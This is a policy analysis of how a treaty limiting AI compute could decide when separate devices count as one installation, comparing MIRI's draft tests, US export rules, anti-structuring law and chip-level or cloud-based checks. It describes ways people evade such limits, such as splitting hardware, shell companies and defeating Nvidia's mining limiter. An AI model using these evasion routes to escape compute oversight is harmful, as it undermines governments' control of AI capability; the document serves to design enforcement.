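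Capping the combined speed of exempt computers in each country would not have made the US export controls on computers work. In late 2000, a thousand new mass-market processors had a combined speed of 6.1 million MTOPS, more than 200 times the threshold for a single machine, and manufacturers expected to produce tens of thousands a month. Ordinary offices and universities would have used up any useful allowance almost immediately. A cap on the total works only when legitimate owners need much less of the exempt item than an evader does. This is true of plutonium and may be true of small servers, but it is clearly not true of phones. An exemption for phones therefore has to rely on each phone being weak and difficult to combine with others.

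The parcels case suggests that growth can damage an exemption as much as technical progress can. A dollar's worth of goods was no more dangerous in 2023 than in 1938, and the exemption gave little trouble for its first half-century. Then the limit rose, officers lost much of their discretion, and online shops made it easy to send a separate parcel to each customer. Exempt computing is exposed to both growth and technical progress.

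Collecting some information about exempt items is the easiest feature to copy. Both failed exemptions also freed people from reporting, so officials found out late how large the exempt total had become. For phones and laptops, manufacturers' annual sales figures would be enough to track the total without identifying any owners.

The exemptions that lasted also had political support. Online shops and their customers benefited from duty-free parcels, and computer makers benefited from higher thresholds, whereas few people make a living from exempt plutonium. An exemption for gaming cards would have similar supporters, which is another reason to expect that governments could raise its limits more easily than lower them.

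### Drones of 249 grams

Any threshold on products also attracts products designed to fit it, such as the chips made for the Chinese market. Since 2015 American hobbyists have had to register drones that weigh more than 250 grams. In 2019 the Chinese company DJI released the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 grams. Japan's limit was then 200 grams, so DJI sold a 199-gram version there with a smaller battery and a much shorter flight time. A later model, the Mini 3 Pro, weighed 249 grams with its standard battery and about 290 with a larger one that buyers could add, as a PC owner can add a graphics card.

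The weight limit is still useful against the danger of falling drones, which was the main reason for the American limit. A 249-gram drone does about the same damage when it falls on someone however good its camera is. The limit gives less protection against spying, because cameras, range and automatic flight have all improved without adding weight. A computing threshold is similar to a weight limit used against spying, because AI models keep improving too.

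Japan lowered its limit to 100 grams in June 2022 and applied it to drones that people already owned, including the 199-gram Mavic Mini. Owners paid a small fee to register and kept their drones. Governments can evidently tighten a threshold after a sale if they require very little of owners. People might also accept having to register a desktop computer, but inspections or a cap on its use would be a much greater burden.

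## Rules for counting separate devices together

Officials who counted only the processors in one computer, or only one buyer's parcels, missed the larger totals that mattered. An exemption for small devices therefore needs a rule for which devices to count together.

A drafter has seven kinds of clause to choose from. The wording and numbers below are only illustrative.

| Rule | Draft wording |
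|---|---|
| Same site | AI hardware in one building counts as one installation. |
| Same owner or controller | AI hardware that one person owns, rents or can direct counts as one installation, wherever it is. |
| Network speed | Machines count as one installation if the links between them carry more than 25 Gbit/s. |
| Joint work | Machines count as one installation if they carry out work that a common operator or program assigns to them. |
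| Purchases | No buyer may receive more than 16 H100-equivalents of exempt hardware in a calendar year from all sellers combined. |
| National ceiling | Exempt desktops and servers in one country may not exceed 5,000 H100-equivalents in total. |
| Ban on structuring | Nobody may divide hardware, purchases or work in order to keep the parts below a threshold. |

### MIRI's three tests

The most developed counting rule for AI hardware is the definition of a "covered chip cluster" in *Article II* of MIRI's draft treaty. Chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents form a covered cluster if they are "physically co-located", have links between their machines that add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or are "networked to perform workloads together". MIRI wrote the definition to stop secret training, but the same definition could be used in an inference limit.

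In the draft's examples, three servers with eight H100s each form a covered cluster if they are in the same building. Two such servers would not, because they have exactly 16 H100s and a covered cluster must have more.

The definition applies to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the threshold. The words "any set of AI chips" should be removed, because a set of chips doesn't have to be connected. Taken literally, the definition would treat 17 H100s in 17 countries as a covered cluster. MIRI presumably did not intend this, since it would make the three tests pointless.

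#### Co-location

Inspectors can apply a same-site test without knowing who owns the chips or what they are used for. The test covers both a room full of gaming PCs and a data centre where 20 tenants each keep a few servers. But the draft doesn't specify how close together the chips must be or for how long. Its definition of AI chips includes the neural processors in phones, so at 0.02 H100-equivalents each, 800 recent phones in one place would exceed the threshold. A crowded train could carry that many. An apartment tower with about 320 typical gaming PCs could also exceed the threshold, even if the residents don't know each other.

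A drafter could fix most of this by counting only hardware installed at the site and controlled by one person. The test would still miss some machines that should be counted together, because an owner can put half of them across the street.

#### 25 Gbit/s

MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s as a compromise, because it wanted a limit that ordinary people would never exceed by accident but that would stop anyone from linking unmonitored clusters to train a dangerous model. AI hardware normally uses faster links than this, and almost no building other than a data centre has an internet connection that fast. Developers generally considered home connections too slow for training, but Rahman's simulation has since undermined that assumption.

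The network test does not work for inference, because text needs so little bandwidth. Sixteen H100s running Kimi K2.5 could generate 250,000 tokens a second, which at four bytes per token would use only about 8 Mbit/s. A single 25 Gbit/s link could therefore carry the output of about 50,000 H100s, or serve about 5,000 if the prompts were ten times as long as the answers. Nearly every home connection would exceed a limit low enough to catch 16 H100s running inference.

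Splitting one model across several machines takes more bandwidth, but not enough to change the result. At 14 kilobytes of activations per token, a 25 Gbit/s link could carry more than 220,000 tokens a second from one machine to the next, nearly as many as 16 H100s could produce.

The draft adds up the bandwidth of all links between separate machines, whereas MIRI's explanation compares 25 Gbit/s with a single internet connection. The two methods give very different results for large numbers of slow devices. For example, 250 homes with 100 Mbit/s connections add up to 25 Gbit/s, and 50,000 phones exchanging data at 1 Mbit/s each add up to 50 Gbit/s. Adding up the links would count many groups of unrelated devices together, while a limit on each link would miss nearly all pooled inference.

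#### Joint work

The third test, "networked to perform workloads together", comes closest to describing the danger. It sets no minimum speed and doesn't require the machines to be near each other. MIRI notes that the test already prohibited training on scattered clusters before the 2026 revision added a memory threshold. Violations were hard to prove, however, because an evader whose hidden node was discovered could deny doing anything wrong.

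Operators could deny even more easily that separate devices were working together if the devices were running inference. An inspector who found a room with 16 H100s running an open-weight model would see something MIRI's draft allows. The data passing in and out would be questions and answers rather than training results.

It is also unclear whether machines answering unrelated questions are performing a workload "together". If each question is a separate workload, a million cars could serve a million customers without forming a cluster. Staff at a telephone call centre also deal with separate callers and never need to speak to each other, but they work for one call centre because one switchboard hands out the calls. A treaty could similarly count machines together if a common operator or program assigns their work, whether or not the machines exchange anything.

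That wording would be too broad by itself. Apple's software controls what runs on every iPhone, so all iPhones could count as one installation whenever their owners used an on-device assistant. The clause should apply only when a device does work for someone other than its user.

### All the conditions or any of them

Joining a definition's tests with "and" rather than "or" can greatly narrow what it covers. According to Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the reporting duty in the US executive order of October 2023 applied only to clusters that met all three of its conditions: being in a single data centre, having networking of 100 Gbit/s, and having a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations a second. At 16-bit precision, that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times MIRI's threshold.

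The order could be narrow because its purpose was to inform the government about the largest training facilities. Hardly anyone would have had to report a cluster by accident. But a company could avoid reporting by dividing its chips between two sites, and Harned pointed out that new methods of distributed training might let developers do this. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, kept the figures for speed and networking but dropped the requirement for a single data centre. The bill would have covered chips spread over several sites with fast links between them, but not machines that need only a slow connection.

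President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. MIRI's "or" is the better choice for an exemption that has to withstand deliberate evasion, because an evader must avoid all three tests at once. It also means the broadest test determines how many innocent people the definition covers, and the co-location test alone would count the phones in a stadium crowd as a cluster.

### Counting by owner or controller

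A rule that counts devices together only when they have the same owner would not add up devices belonging to different people, but it would still cover a company that spread its servers over several buildings. US export rules contain wording that could be used for this. They limit where approved companies may put their computing power, and the limit applies to chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities", according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a customs information site. Read strictly, this could leave out sister companies, which have the same parent but don't own each other. Counting everything under the same ultimate parent would be safer.

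Ownership is a poor basis for counting devices together when people rent them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, under a 2009 opinion that the government repeated in 2014, US export controls did not apply to selling computing power over the internet. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore use somebody else's. The November 2026 rule narrowed this gap. It covers what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "direct or indirect access", so it still applies when an intermediary rents the chips and passes on the service.

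The rule counts "linked data centers" together when applying its limit of about 760 H100-equivalents. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This wording suits inference much better than a network-speed test does, because an inference service distributes unrelated questions by balancing workloads. But if the "and" means that sites must do all three things, an operator who balances requests but keeps separate data at each site might escape the limit.

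Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether the government would count them together, and to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and the government may want that separation. But it also shows how quickly owners begin arranging their computers to avoid being counted together.

Control is harder to define than ownership because a software maker can direct machines it doesn't own. Carmakers can do this, and so can Microsoft, which updates more than a billion PCs. If the ability to send an update counted as control, every large software company would become the operator of a huge cluster on the day the treaty took effect. But a rule that counted only actual use would let a maker prepare everything and start before anyone reacted. The rule could reasonably treat a maker as having control once it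 installs software that accepts work for outsiders, since this is a definite event that the maker's engineers would know about.

### Limits on purchases

Officials could count hardware at purchase, which is easier than finding it later. The best example is the exemption for small orders in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and capped the number most countries could receive. The exemption would have let a customer outside China and other countries under US arms embargoes buy chips with up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

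According to the copy of the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws, the annual limit counted together all shipments to a customer from all exporters, including those sent through intermediaries. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer couldn't multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Each customer had to certify that it hadn't used up its allowance, and tell the government once it had.

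Exporters had to notify the government before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s. For smaller shipments, they only had to send a copy of the customer's certificate within 30 days afterwards. A customer could therefore receive nearly the whole allowance in nine shipments of about 188 H100s each, and officials would learn of each shipment only after it had left.

The bigger problem was the number of customers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that small orders did not count towards the national limit of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025–27. Ten unrelated companies that each bought the small-order maximum for three years would together have 51,000, more than the national limit. In its March 2025 advice to the White House, Anthropic objected that orders worth about $40 million could go ahead without review, and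 recommended a lower limit on such orders to reduce smuggling. Reuters reported the following month that officials were considering cutting that limit to 500 H100s.

The lower limit was never tested, because the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Because the rule treated separate companies as separate customers, smugglers would have responded to a lower limit by setting up more companies, at perhaps a few thousand dollars each, to obtain chips worth millions.

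Early in 2026, US officials drafted a replacement that also depended on the size of an order. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators. The government never published the draft, so the public knows its contents only from leaks. These described three levels:

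| Size of purchase | Approximate H100-equivalents | Reported treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300 chips | up to 3,800 | Simpler review, with some exemptions |
| More than 1,000 | 3,800 to 760,000 | Government approval before applying for a licence |
| More than 200,000 | over 760,000 | Security promises from the host government and investment in American AI |

The conversion uses CSIS's figures, in which a GB300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, equals almost four H100s. On that basis, the draft's lowest level was more than twice as generous as the old exemption. The market research firm TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, says the top level applied to chips that a single company owned in one country. A company with chips in two countries could apparently have had 200,000 in each without reaching the top level.

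Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) predicted that even small buyers would have to show a business record from before October 2022, to keep out shell companies. This check is sensible for orders worth tens of millions of dollars, though it would exclude every new company. It would be absurd for someone buying a desktop computer. The government withdrew the draft rule on 13 March 2026 without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

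An annual limit also lets hardware accumulate. If a treaty allowed each buyer 16 H100-equivalents of exempt hardware a year, a buyer who bought the full allowance every year would have 80 after five years, minus whatever had broken. The limit should therefore apply to the total a buyer holds, with purchases as evidence. For phones and laptops, collecting that evidence would require recording who bought every device, and an allowance of 800 phones per person would not affect anyone who needs to be restricted.

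### A national ceiling

The Diffusion Rule did count what each country held. It set a national limit of 790 million TPP of "cumulative installed base" for 2025–27, excluding chips that arrived before 2025. Officials would add up the chips they had licensed for each country and normally refuse further licences once the total reached the limit. A country could get up to double the allowance by giving the United States security assurances.

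A treaty could use the same method for exempt desktops and servers. It would be useful against a government that helps its own companies evade the limit, because the total doesn't depend on how many owners there are. It would be much less useful against one evader among many honest owners.

A national ceiling also needs a rule for what happens when a country reaches it. If the exempt devices in a country already total 5,000 H100-equivalents, the next clinic that wants a small server can't have one, even though it has done nothing wrong. The government could auction permits, or require large owners to register their devices, which would then no longer count toward the exempt total, but either method would turn the exemption into a licensing system.

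Countries would also argue about the size of the limit. CSIS warned that governments would resent limits that kept them permanently behind, and might look for technology that the United States did not control. It calculated that the computing power of 50,000 H100s equals that of only about 13,000 GB300s, or 6,400 of the chips likely to be on sale in 2027. A ceiling in H100-equivalents would therefore allow fewer machines every year, and governments that count machines rather than computing speed would see this as a cut, even if each new machine did as much as several old ones.

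### Making the splitting itself an offence

All these limits invite people to stay just below them. American banking law deals with this by punishing the attempt.

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. If a bank knows that several transactions on the same day are for the same person, it must add them together. A customer could still avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, or by using two banks. Since 1986 it has been a crime to divide transactions in order to avoid a report, even if the money is legal and each deposit is below the threshold. The penalty is up to five years in prison.

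That reason is hard to prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000 brought $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him that it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew that splitting the money was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months, so prosecutors now have to show only that a person knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it.

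The equivalent for computing would be showing that an owner knew about the threshold and divided the hardware to stay below it. Thirty rooms with 15 H100s each would look suspicious, just as thirty deposits of $9,900 do. But the owner might also have chosen 15 to fit the electricity supply or the budget. Emails, identical rental contracts and a common installer would be better evidence than the number alone.

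Banks provide much of the evidence in cash cases, because they must also report suspicious patterns below $10,000. A treaty could give sellers of AI desktops and servers a similar duty. This duty would not work for phones, because large repeat orders of phones are normal.

The banking law has also hurt people who had nothing to hide. The government seized the accounts of shopkeepers who regularly deposited slightly less than $10,000, sometimes because their insurance covered only that much cash. A Treasury inspector found in 2017 that most of the money in the seizure cases he sampled came from legal businesses, and Congress restricted such seizures two years later. A treaty should therefore let owners correct an honest mistake by registering, and reserve criminal penalties for people who hid what they were doing.

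A ban on structuring cannot replace the other rules. It doesn't cover someone who never divides anything, such as a carmaker whose customers each buy one car. A government that hides its own chips by splitting them up will not prosecute itself, so the treaty would have to make such splitting a violation by the state.

### Five cases

The rules give different answers in the following cases, which use MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and the typical speeds given earlier.

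If 50,000 people with recent phones are in a stadium, their phones together have the speed of about 1,000 H100s, more than 60 times the threshold. The rules should not count these phones together, because they don't work together on any computation and their owners leave after two hours.

A university has 40 workstations in one building, each with an RTX 5090. Their combined speed is 16.9 H100-equivalents, and their combined memory is 1,280 GB, exactly MIRI's revised limit. Students use them separately by day, and an ordinary network connects them at 1 Gbit/s per machine. This is the most debatable case, but the workstations should be counted together. The university could run them as one inference service every night, and an inspector could not distinguish them from the same machines in a company's basement. If the university used DGX Sparks instead, the combined speed would be only about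 5 H100-equivalents, but the memory would be 5,120 GB, four times the limit.

If a carmaker installs software that lets it send paying customers' questions to two million parked cars, the cars should be counted together, even though each has a different owner. At a TPP of 1,150 each, they have the combined speed of about 145,000 H100s.

In a volunteer network, 20,000 owners of gaming PCs run a program that accepts questions from anyone. The network is about as fast as 1,000 H100s. The PCs should be counted together because one user could take up most of the network's capacity, even though no company owns it and the people who wrote the program may no longer be involved.

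A government could put 15 H100s in each of 1,000 small server rooms, under the names of different companies, and have the rooms share work over normal internet connections. The rules should count all 15,000 H100s together, even though each room is below the thresholds for both speed and memory.

"Yes" in the table means that the rule gives the right answer.

| Rule | Stadium | University | Carmaker | Volunteers | State |
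|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same site | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same owner or controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if inspectors can trace control |
| More than 25 Gbit/s on any link | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Joint work | Yes | Only while the machines run together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purchases per year | Yes | Only if the university bought them all in one year | No | No | No |
| National ceiling of 5,000 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if the government reports honestly |
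| Ban on structuring | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| MIRI's three tests together | No | Yes | Only if separate questions are one workload | Only if separate questions are one workload | Only if separate questions are one workload |
| US order of 2023 | Yes | No | No | No | No |

How well the national ceiling works depends heavily on where it is set. At the Diffusion Rule's level of about 50,000, the government could build three such networks without exceeding it. The 2023 order does not cover even the carmaker's fleet, which exceeds its speed condition, because the cars are not in one data centre.

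### The smallest combination

No single rule is right in all five cases, but the rules on control and joint work make up for each other's failures. Control misses the volunteers, who have no common owner. Joint work misses the university's machines when students are using them separately. Two clauses would therefore be enough to classify all five correctly:

> AI hardware that one person owns, rents or operates counts as one installation, wherever it is. This includes hardware held by companies with the same ultimate parent and by anyone acting for that person. A government counts as one person. Phones, ordinary laptops and computers installed in vehicles do not count under this clause.

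> Devices of any kind count as one installation if they run software that lets a common operator or program assign them AI inference work for anyone other than the device's own user.

The stadium's phones meet neither clause. If an app made them answer strangers' questions, they would meet the joint-work clause, as they should. The university's workstations count because they have one owner. The carmaker's fleet counts from the day the carmaker installs the software, but cars whose computers are used only for driving never count. The state's rooms count under both clauses, so if inspectors can't prove who is behind the companies, they can look for the common source of the work.

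The control clause leaves out phones and ordinary laptops, which matters for large employers. Otherwise, a company that gave its staff 1,000 basic AI laptops would have 20 H100-equivalents and need to register. This exclusion does little to help evaders, because these devices hold only small models. If someone made them work together, the joint-work clause would apply.

The control clause has drawbacks. An animation studio would exceed the threshold with 38 workstations like the university's, even if they were in different cities. Almost every national government would exceed it as soon as its hospitals and ministries bought a few dozen AI servers, and defence ministries would dislike declaring theirs. A higher threshold for hardware spread over many sites would spare the studios, but it would also make it easier for a state to hide hardware. Registration without routine inspections seems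 a better concession for small owners. Any concession for governments may recreate the problem.

Neither clause covers 20 independent tenants who each have 15 H100s in the same data centre. If drafters consider that dangerous, they could keep MIRI's co-location test for buildings used mainly for computing and require the building's operator to register. This rule would not affect stadiums or apartment towers.

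The rules are weakest for the volunteer network. It counts under the joint-work clause, but somebody has to register it. If a company runs the program that distributes the questions, that company can be given the duty. If the PCs find each other without a central server, a treaty could instead place the duty on anyone who uses more than 16 H100-equivalents of the network at a time. The US rule of November 2026 similarly measures what a data centre supplies to a particular group of customers. If each user took only a small share, nobody would have to register the network, but it would mostly be redistributing computing power that its members were already allowed to have.

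A ban on structuring would be a useful third clause, although none of the five cases strictly needs it. The accountant who sets up 1,000 companies and the contractor who fits out 1,000 identical rooms could otherwise say that registering the cluster was someone else's job. The ban would put both at risk of prosecution in any country that enforced the treaty, even if the government that hired them did not enforce it.

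## Checking that the exemption is respected

Counting rules only help if somebody notices when devices should be counted together. Governments could check at the factory, inside the chip, in sellers' records, with whoever assigns work to a pool of devices, and where the machines are located. Factory checks place almost no burden on owners but show only what a device can do. Checks closer to the user reveal more about what people are doing, but are more intrusive.

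### At the factory

Before each new model went on sale, an independent laboratory could test whether it qualified for the exemption. This is called type approval, and phones already go through it for their radios. National regulators would publish a list of approved models, so a customs officer could look up a model number instead of interpreting a data sheet. If testing a phone model cost $100,000 and the maker sold a million units, the test would add only ten cents to the price of each. At the same testing cost, a workshop that assembled 500 PCs a year would have to add $200 to each, so regulators should let small assemblers rely on the test results for their components.

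Approval shows that a design is within the limits, but regulators would also need to know how many units exist. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory. According to the notes to MIRI's draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, mostly on a process that only two or three plants can run. Phone and laptop chips come from more places, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips more advanced than 14 nanometres in 2023. Inspectors could compare their counts with manufacturers' sales of approved products. A large gap would suggest that somebody was mounting loose phone or gaming chips on other boards.

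According to the same notes on If Anyone Builds It, inspectors could easily distinguish AI chips from phone chips made in the same plants, because AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Those features distinguish an H100, but a DGX Spark uses the same type of memory as a phone, and phones have matrix circuits too. To check desktops, inspectors would need the list of approved models.

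Factory counts don't burden owners or reveal anything about them. Manufacturers might object more, since sales figures are commercially sensitive. Apple, for example, has not published iPhone unit sales since 2018.

### Limits built into the chip

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, published a paper on technical features that could justify exempting chips from export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security had asked for such ideas three months earlier. The paper describes two mechanisms and, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, examines how attackers might defeat them.

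One mechanism, the "fixed set", lets each chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of other chips approved in advance. Its connection to anything else is slow. A buyer could use eight chips together but could not combine a thousand such groups into one fast training cluster. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) suggests letting the exporter update the group size and the speed limit, because training methods change faster than chips do.

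RAND's other mechanism is a licence that expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that in RAND's version a chip without a valid licence would drop to 1% of its normal speed. It compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already have. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that runs out with use instead of time. A cryptographic key unlocks a set number of operations, after which the chip slows down or stops until the operator gets another key.

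An expired licence should not by itself make a chip exempt. An H100 slowed to 1% of its speed when its licence expired would have a TPP of about 158, less than half that of a recent flagship phone, but it would keep its 80 GB of memory. If the slowdown affected only arithmetic, the chip could still generate about 600 tokens a second in bulk with an 8-billion-parameter model, slightly more than the iPhone in the earlier example.

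A licence that counts operations is the only one of these mechanisms that would limit inference directly, because it caps the total number of operations, whatever they are for. A treaty could use such a licence to exempt small servers, for example by giving a clinic's machine a monthly allowance large enough for its X-rays. It would suit phones and cars poorly, because a device that needs regular permission to keep working is hardly exempt, and owners would have to renew licences for billions of machines that are individually harmless. In an earlier report, CNAS (2024) thought that operating licences should be used primarily on data-centre AI chips.

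### How ready these mechanisms are

Neither fixed sets nor licensing was in use by late 2026. Rahman wrote in May that neither existed on current hardware, and that manufacturers could not add them to chips that lack the right firmware. By contrast, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that existing AI chips with some fairly common security features might support licensing within a year through a firmware update.

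*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 mechanisms by readiness, puts licences enforced by hardware among those that still need research and development. It rates limits on links between chips as speculative if they must be built into the chip itself. The H100 already has counters that record its operations and memory use, but engineers designed them to find faults, and firmware can access them. A more secure design would put up to 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, of about 40,000 transistors each. All 10,000 would equal 0.5% of an H100's transistors, or 2% of those in Apple's 2023 phone chip, so space on the chip isn't the main obstacle.

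Time is a bigger problem. The paper cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If chip makers began now, the controls would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. At today's rates of progress, a desktop would match the present ability of 16 H100s several years before then.

Governments have got further with checking where chips are. Usually, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal can make the round trip faster than light. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that governments could introduce such checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It recommended following up leads from the checks with physical inspections,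 and warned that policymakers had paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

Nvidia now requires cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept site audits, certificates from American companies or timed messages. The chip industry's trade association has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that tracking chips was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite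 Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The defence bill had not yet passed.

These location checks would do little to verify that an exemption is respected. They can show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but not that 200 desktops are in the same room. They also give no information about what a chip is doing.

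### Why limiting links does little

A fixed set slows the links between groups of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built and tested a simple version of this limit in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher. They wanted to block large training runs while letting inference continue, so their results show why slowing the links would not help enforce an inference limit.

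Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected two computers, each with two A100 chips, and measured the data passing between them. Averaged over five minutes, training sent about 1 GB a second and inference with a language model about 10 KB a second, a 100,000-fold difference. Image generation peaked at around 700 KB a second, so they proposed a cap of 1 MB a second. They also tried a training method in which the computers exchanged results only once every 500 steps. This cut the data from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it still produced bursts of 150 to 200 MB a second, which their monitor could easily distinguish from inference.

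They acknowledge the weaknesses. Their monitor is software on the owner's own computers, which makes it "trivially spoofable", and four chips represent a data centre poorly. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference and might stay under the cap. Loading a model onto the chips also breaks the limit, so operators would need an exception. At 1 MB a second, loading Kimi K2.5's 560 GB would take six and a half days.

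Separate copies of a model don't need to communicate, so a thousand groups of 16 H100s could each run Kimi K2.5 at full speed without any group exceeding the cap.

The cap would hinder an evader who split one large model across several machines, because at 14 KB of activations per token, each link could carry only about 70 tokens a second. But the evader could avoid this by buying machines that each have enough memory to hold the whole model.

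Governments couldn't impose such a cap on homes either. A household limited to 1 MB a second couldn't stream high-resolution films, and a 100 GB video game would take more than a day to download.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict one use of a consumer product. During a shortage of graphics cards in 2020 and 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying cards that gamers wanted. Mining earns money by repeating a particular calculation, and gaming cards were very good at the one used by the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that was supposed to detect this calculation and halve the card's mining speed. The Tom's Guide article *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 mining limiter has an embarrassingly easy workaround* explains that the limiter was meant to make the card less attractive to miners without affecting games.

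The limiter failed within weeks. PC Gamer already considered it almost irrelevant on that card in *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*. Nvidia's newer versions on later cards lasted longer, but after about a year people had completely defeated those too, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. The hardware news site TechPowerUp judged that the limiter had not eased the shortage. Demand fell only when cryptocurrency prices crashed and Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need graphics cards.

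Nvidia had several advantages that a treaty would lack. It controlled the chip, firmware and driver software, and it had to recognise only one well-known calculation. It also only had to make mining less profitable, not stop it. Inference is much harder to single out, because the matrix multiplication it relies on also sharpens images in modern games and removes noise from video calls. A limiter that slowed all matrix multiplication would annoy most owners, and one that tried to recognise language models would have to keep up with every new design.

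A treaty could make it illegal to defeat the limiter, which might deter companies. It would have less effect on individuals at home, and one person who finds a method can share it with others. The later versions lasted a year, which might be useful to a maker that kept improving them on new products, but on cards already sold a limiter would at best delay unrestricted use.

### Sales records

Sellers could report large purchases of exempt hardware, and a national regulator could add up the reports for each buyer. For DGX Sparks, 11 of which together exceed MIRI's memory threshold, sellers might have to report anyone who bought more than five in a year. The regulator would then learn about most large groups of machines before they were complete, and almost no private buyers would appear in the records. Phones and ordinary laptops would need no reports.

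Sales records show who bought the machines but not where they went next. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. A shell company that takes hours or days to set up can take years to uncover. Second-hand sales are even harder to trace, because one owner can sell a gaming card to another without a shop.

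Rahman has more confidence in financial records because large training runs are expensive. He estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $441 million in hardware, and investigators could easily detect a private company in a market economy spending that much. This doesn't apply to small-scale inference, because the eight DGX Sparks that can run a trillion-parameter model cost no more than many small businesses spend on computers every year.

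### Whoever hands out the work

Cloud companies can see more of how their machines are used than shops can, because the machines stay in their buildings. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for these companies to catch customers who split a large training run into pieces that each stay below a reporting threshold.

The analysis rests on five main assumptions: fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training; these companies can record how much computation each job uses, how fast it runs, and how much data it sends; they know who their customers are; they can share reports on large jobs with each other or with a regulator; and a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, since a model that took three years or more would be out of date.

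Their method has two stages. The first compares each job with three thresholds, for total operations, speed and the bandwidth between machines. A job counts as training if it meets all three thresholds or if the customer declares it to be training. Other jobs count as possible training if they meet one or two thresholds, and are cleared if they meet none. If the law required reports at 10^26 operations, they would set the first-stage threshold for total operations at 10^24, so that somebody who divided a run into a hundred pieces would still be noticed.

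In the second stage, the company examines all of one customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It adds together jobs that follow one another, because a developer could pass a half-trained model from one to the next. It also adds together jobs that run at the same time if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If a total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is too high, the company flags the customer for inspection.

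Seferis and Fist conclude that this method would catch every way of splitting training they could think of, except training in which the separate jobs exchange almost no data, which they regard as unproven at the frontier. A customer can add fake activity to disguise training, but that only increases the totals. They reached this conclusion by argument and did not run the method on real customers' jobs, and they note that the public records of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. The method also examines one customer at a time, so a developer with several convincing false identities could defeat it.

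The method misses inference because jobs that answer separate questions exchange no data. To check an inference limit, a cloud company could more simply add up the speed of all the chips that one customer is renting at the same time. It needs those figures for its bills anyway. It would not have to decide whether a job was training, but it would still have to know who the customer was.

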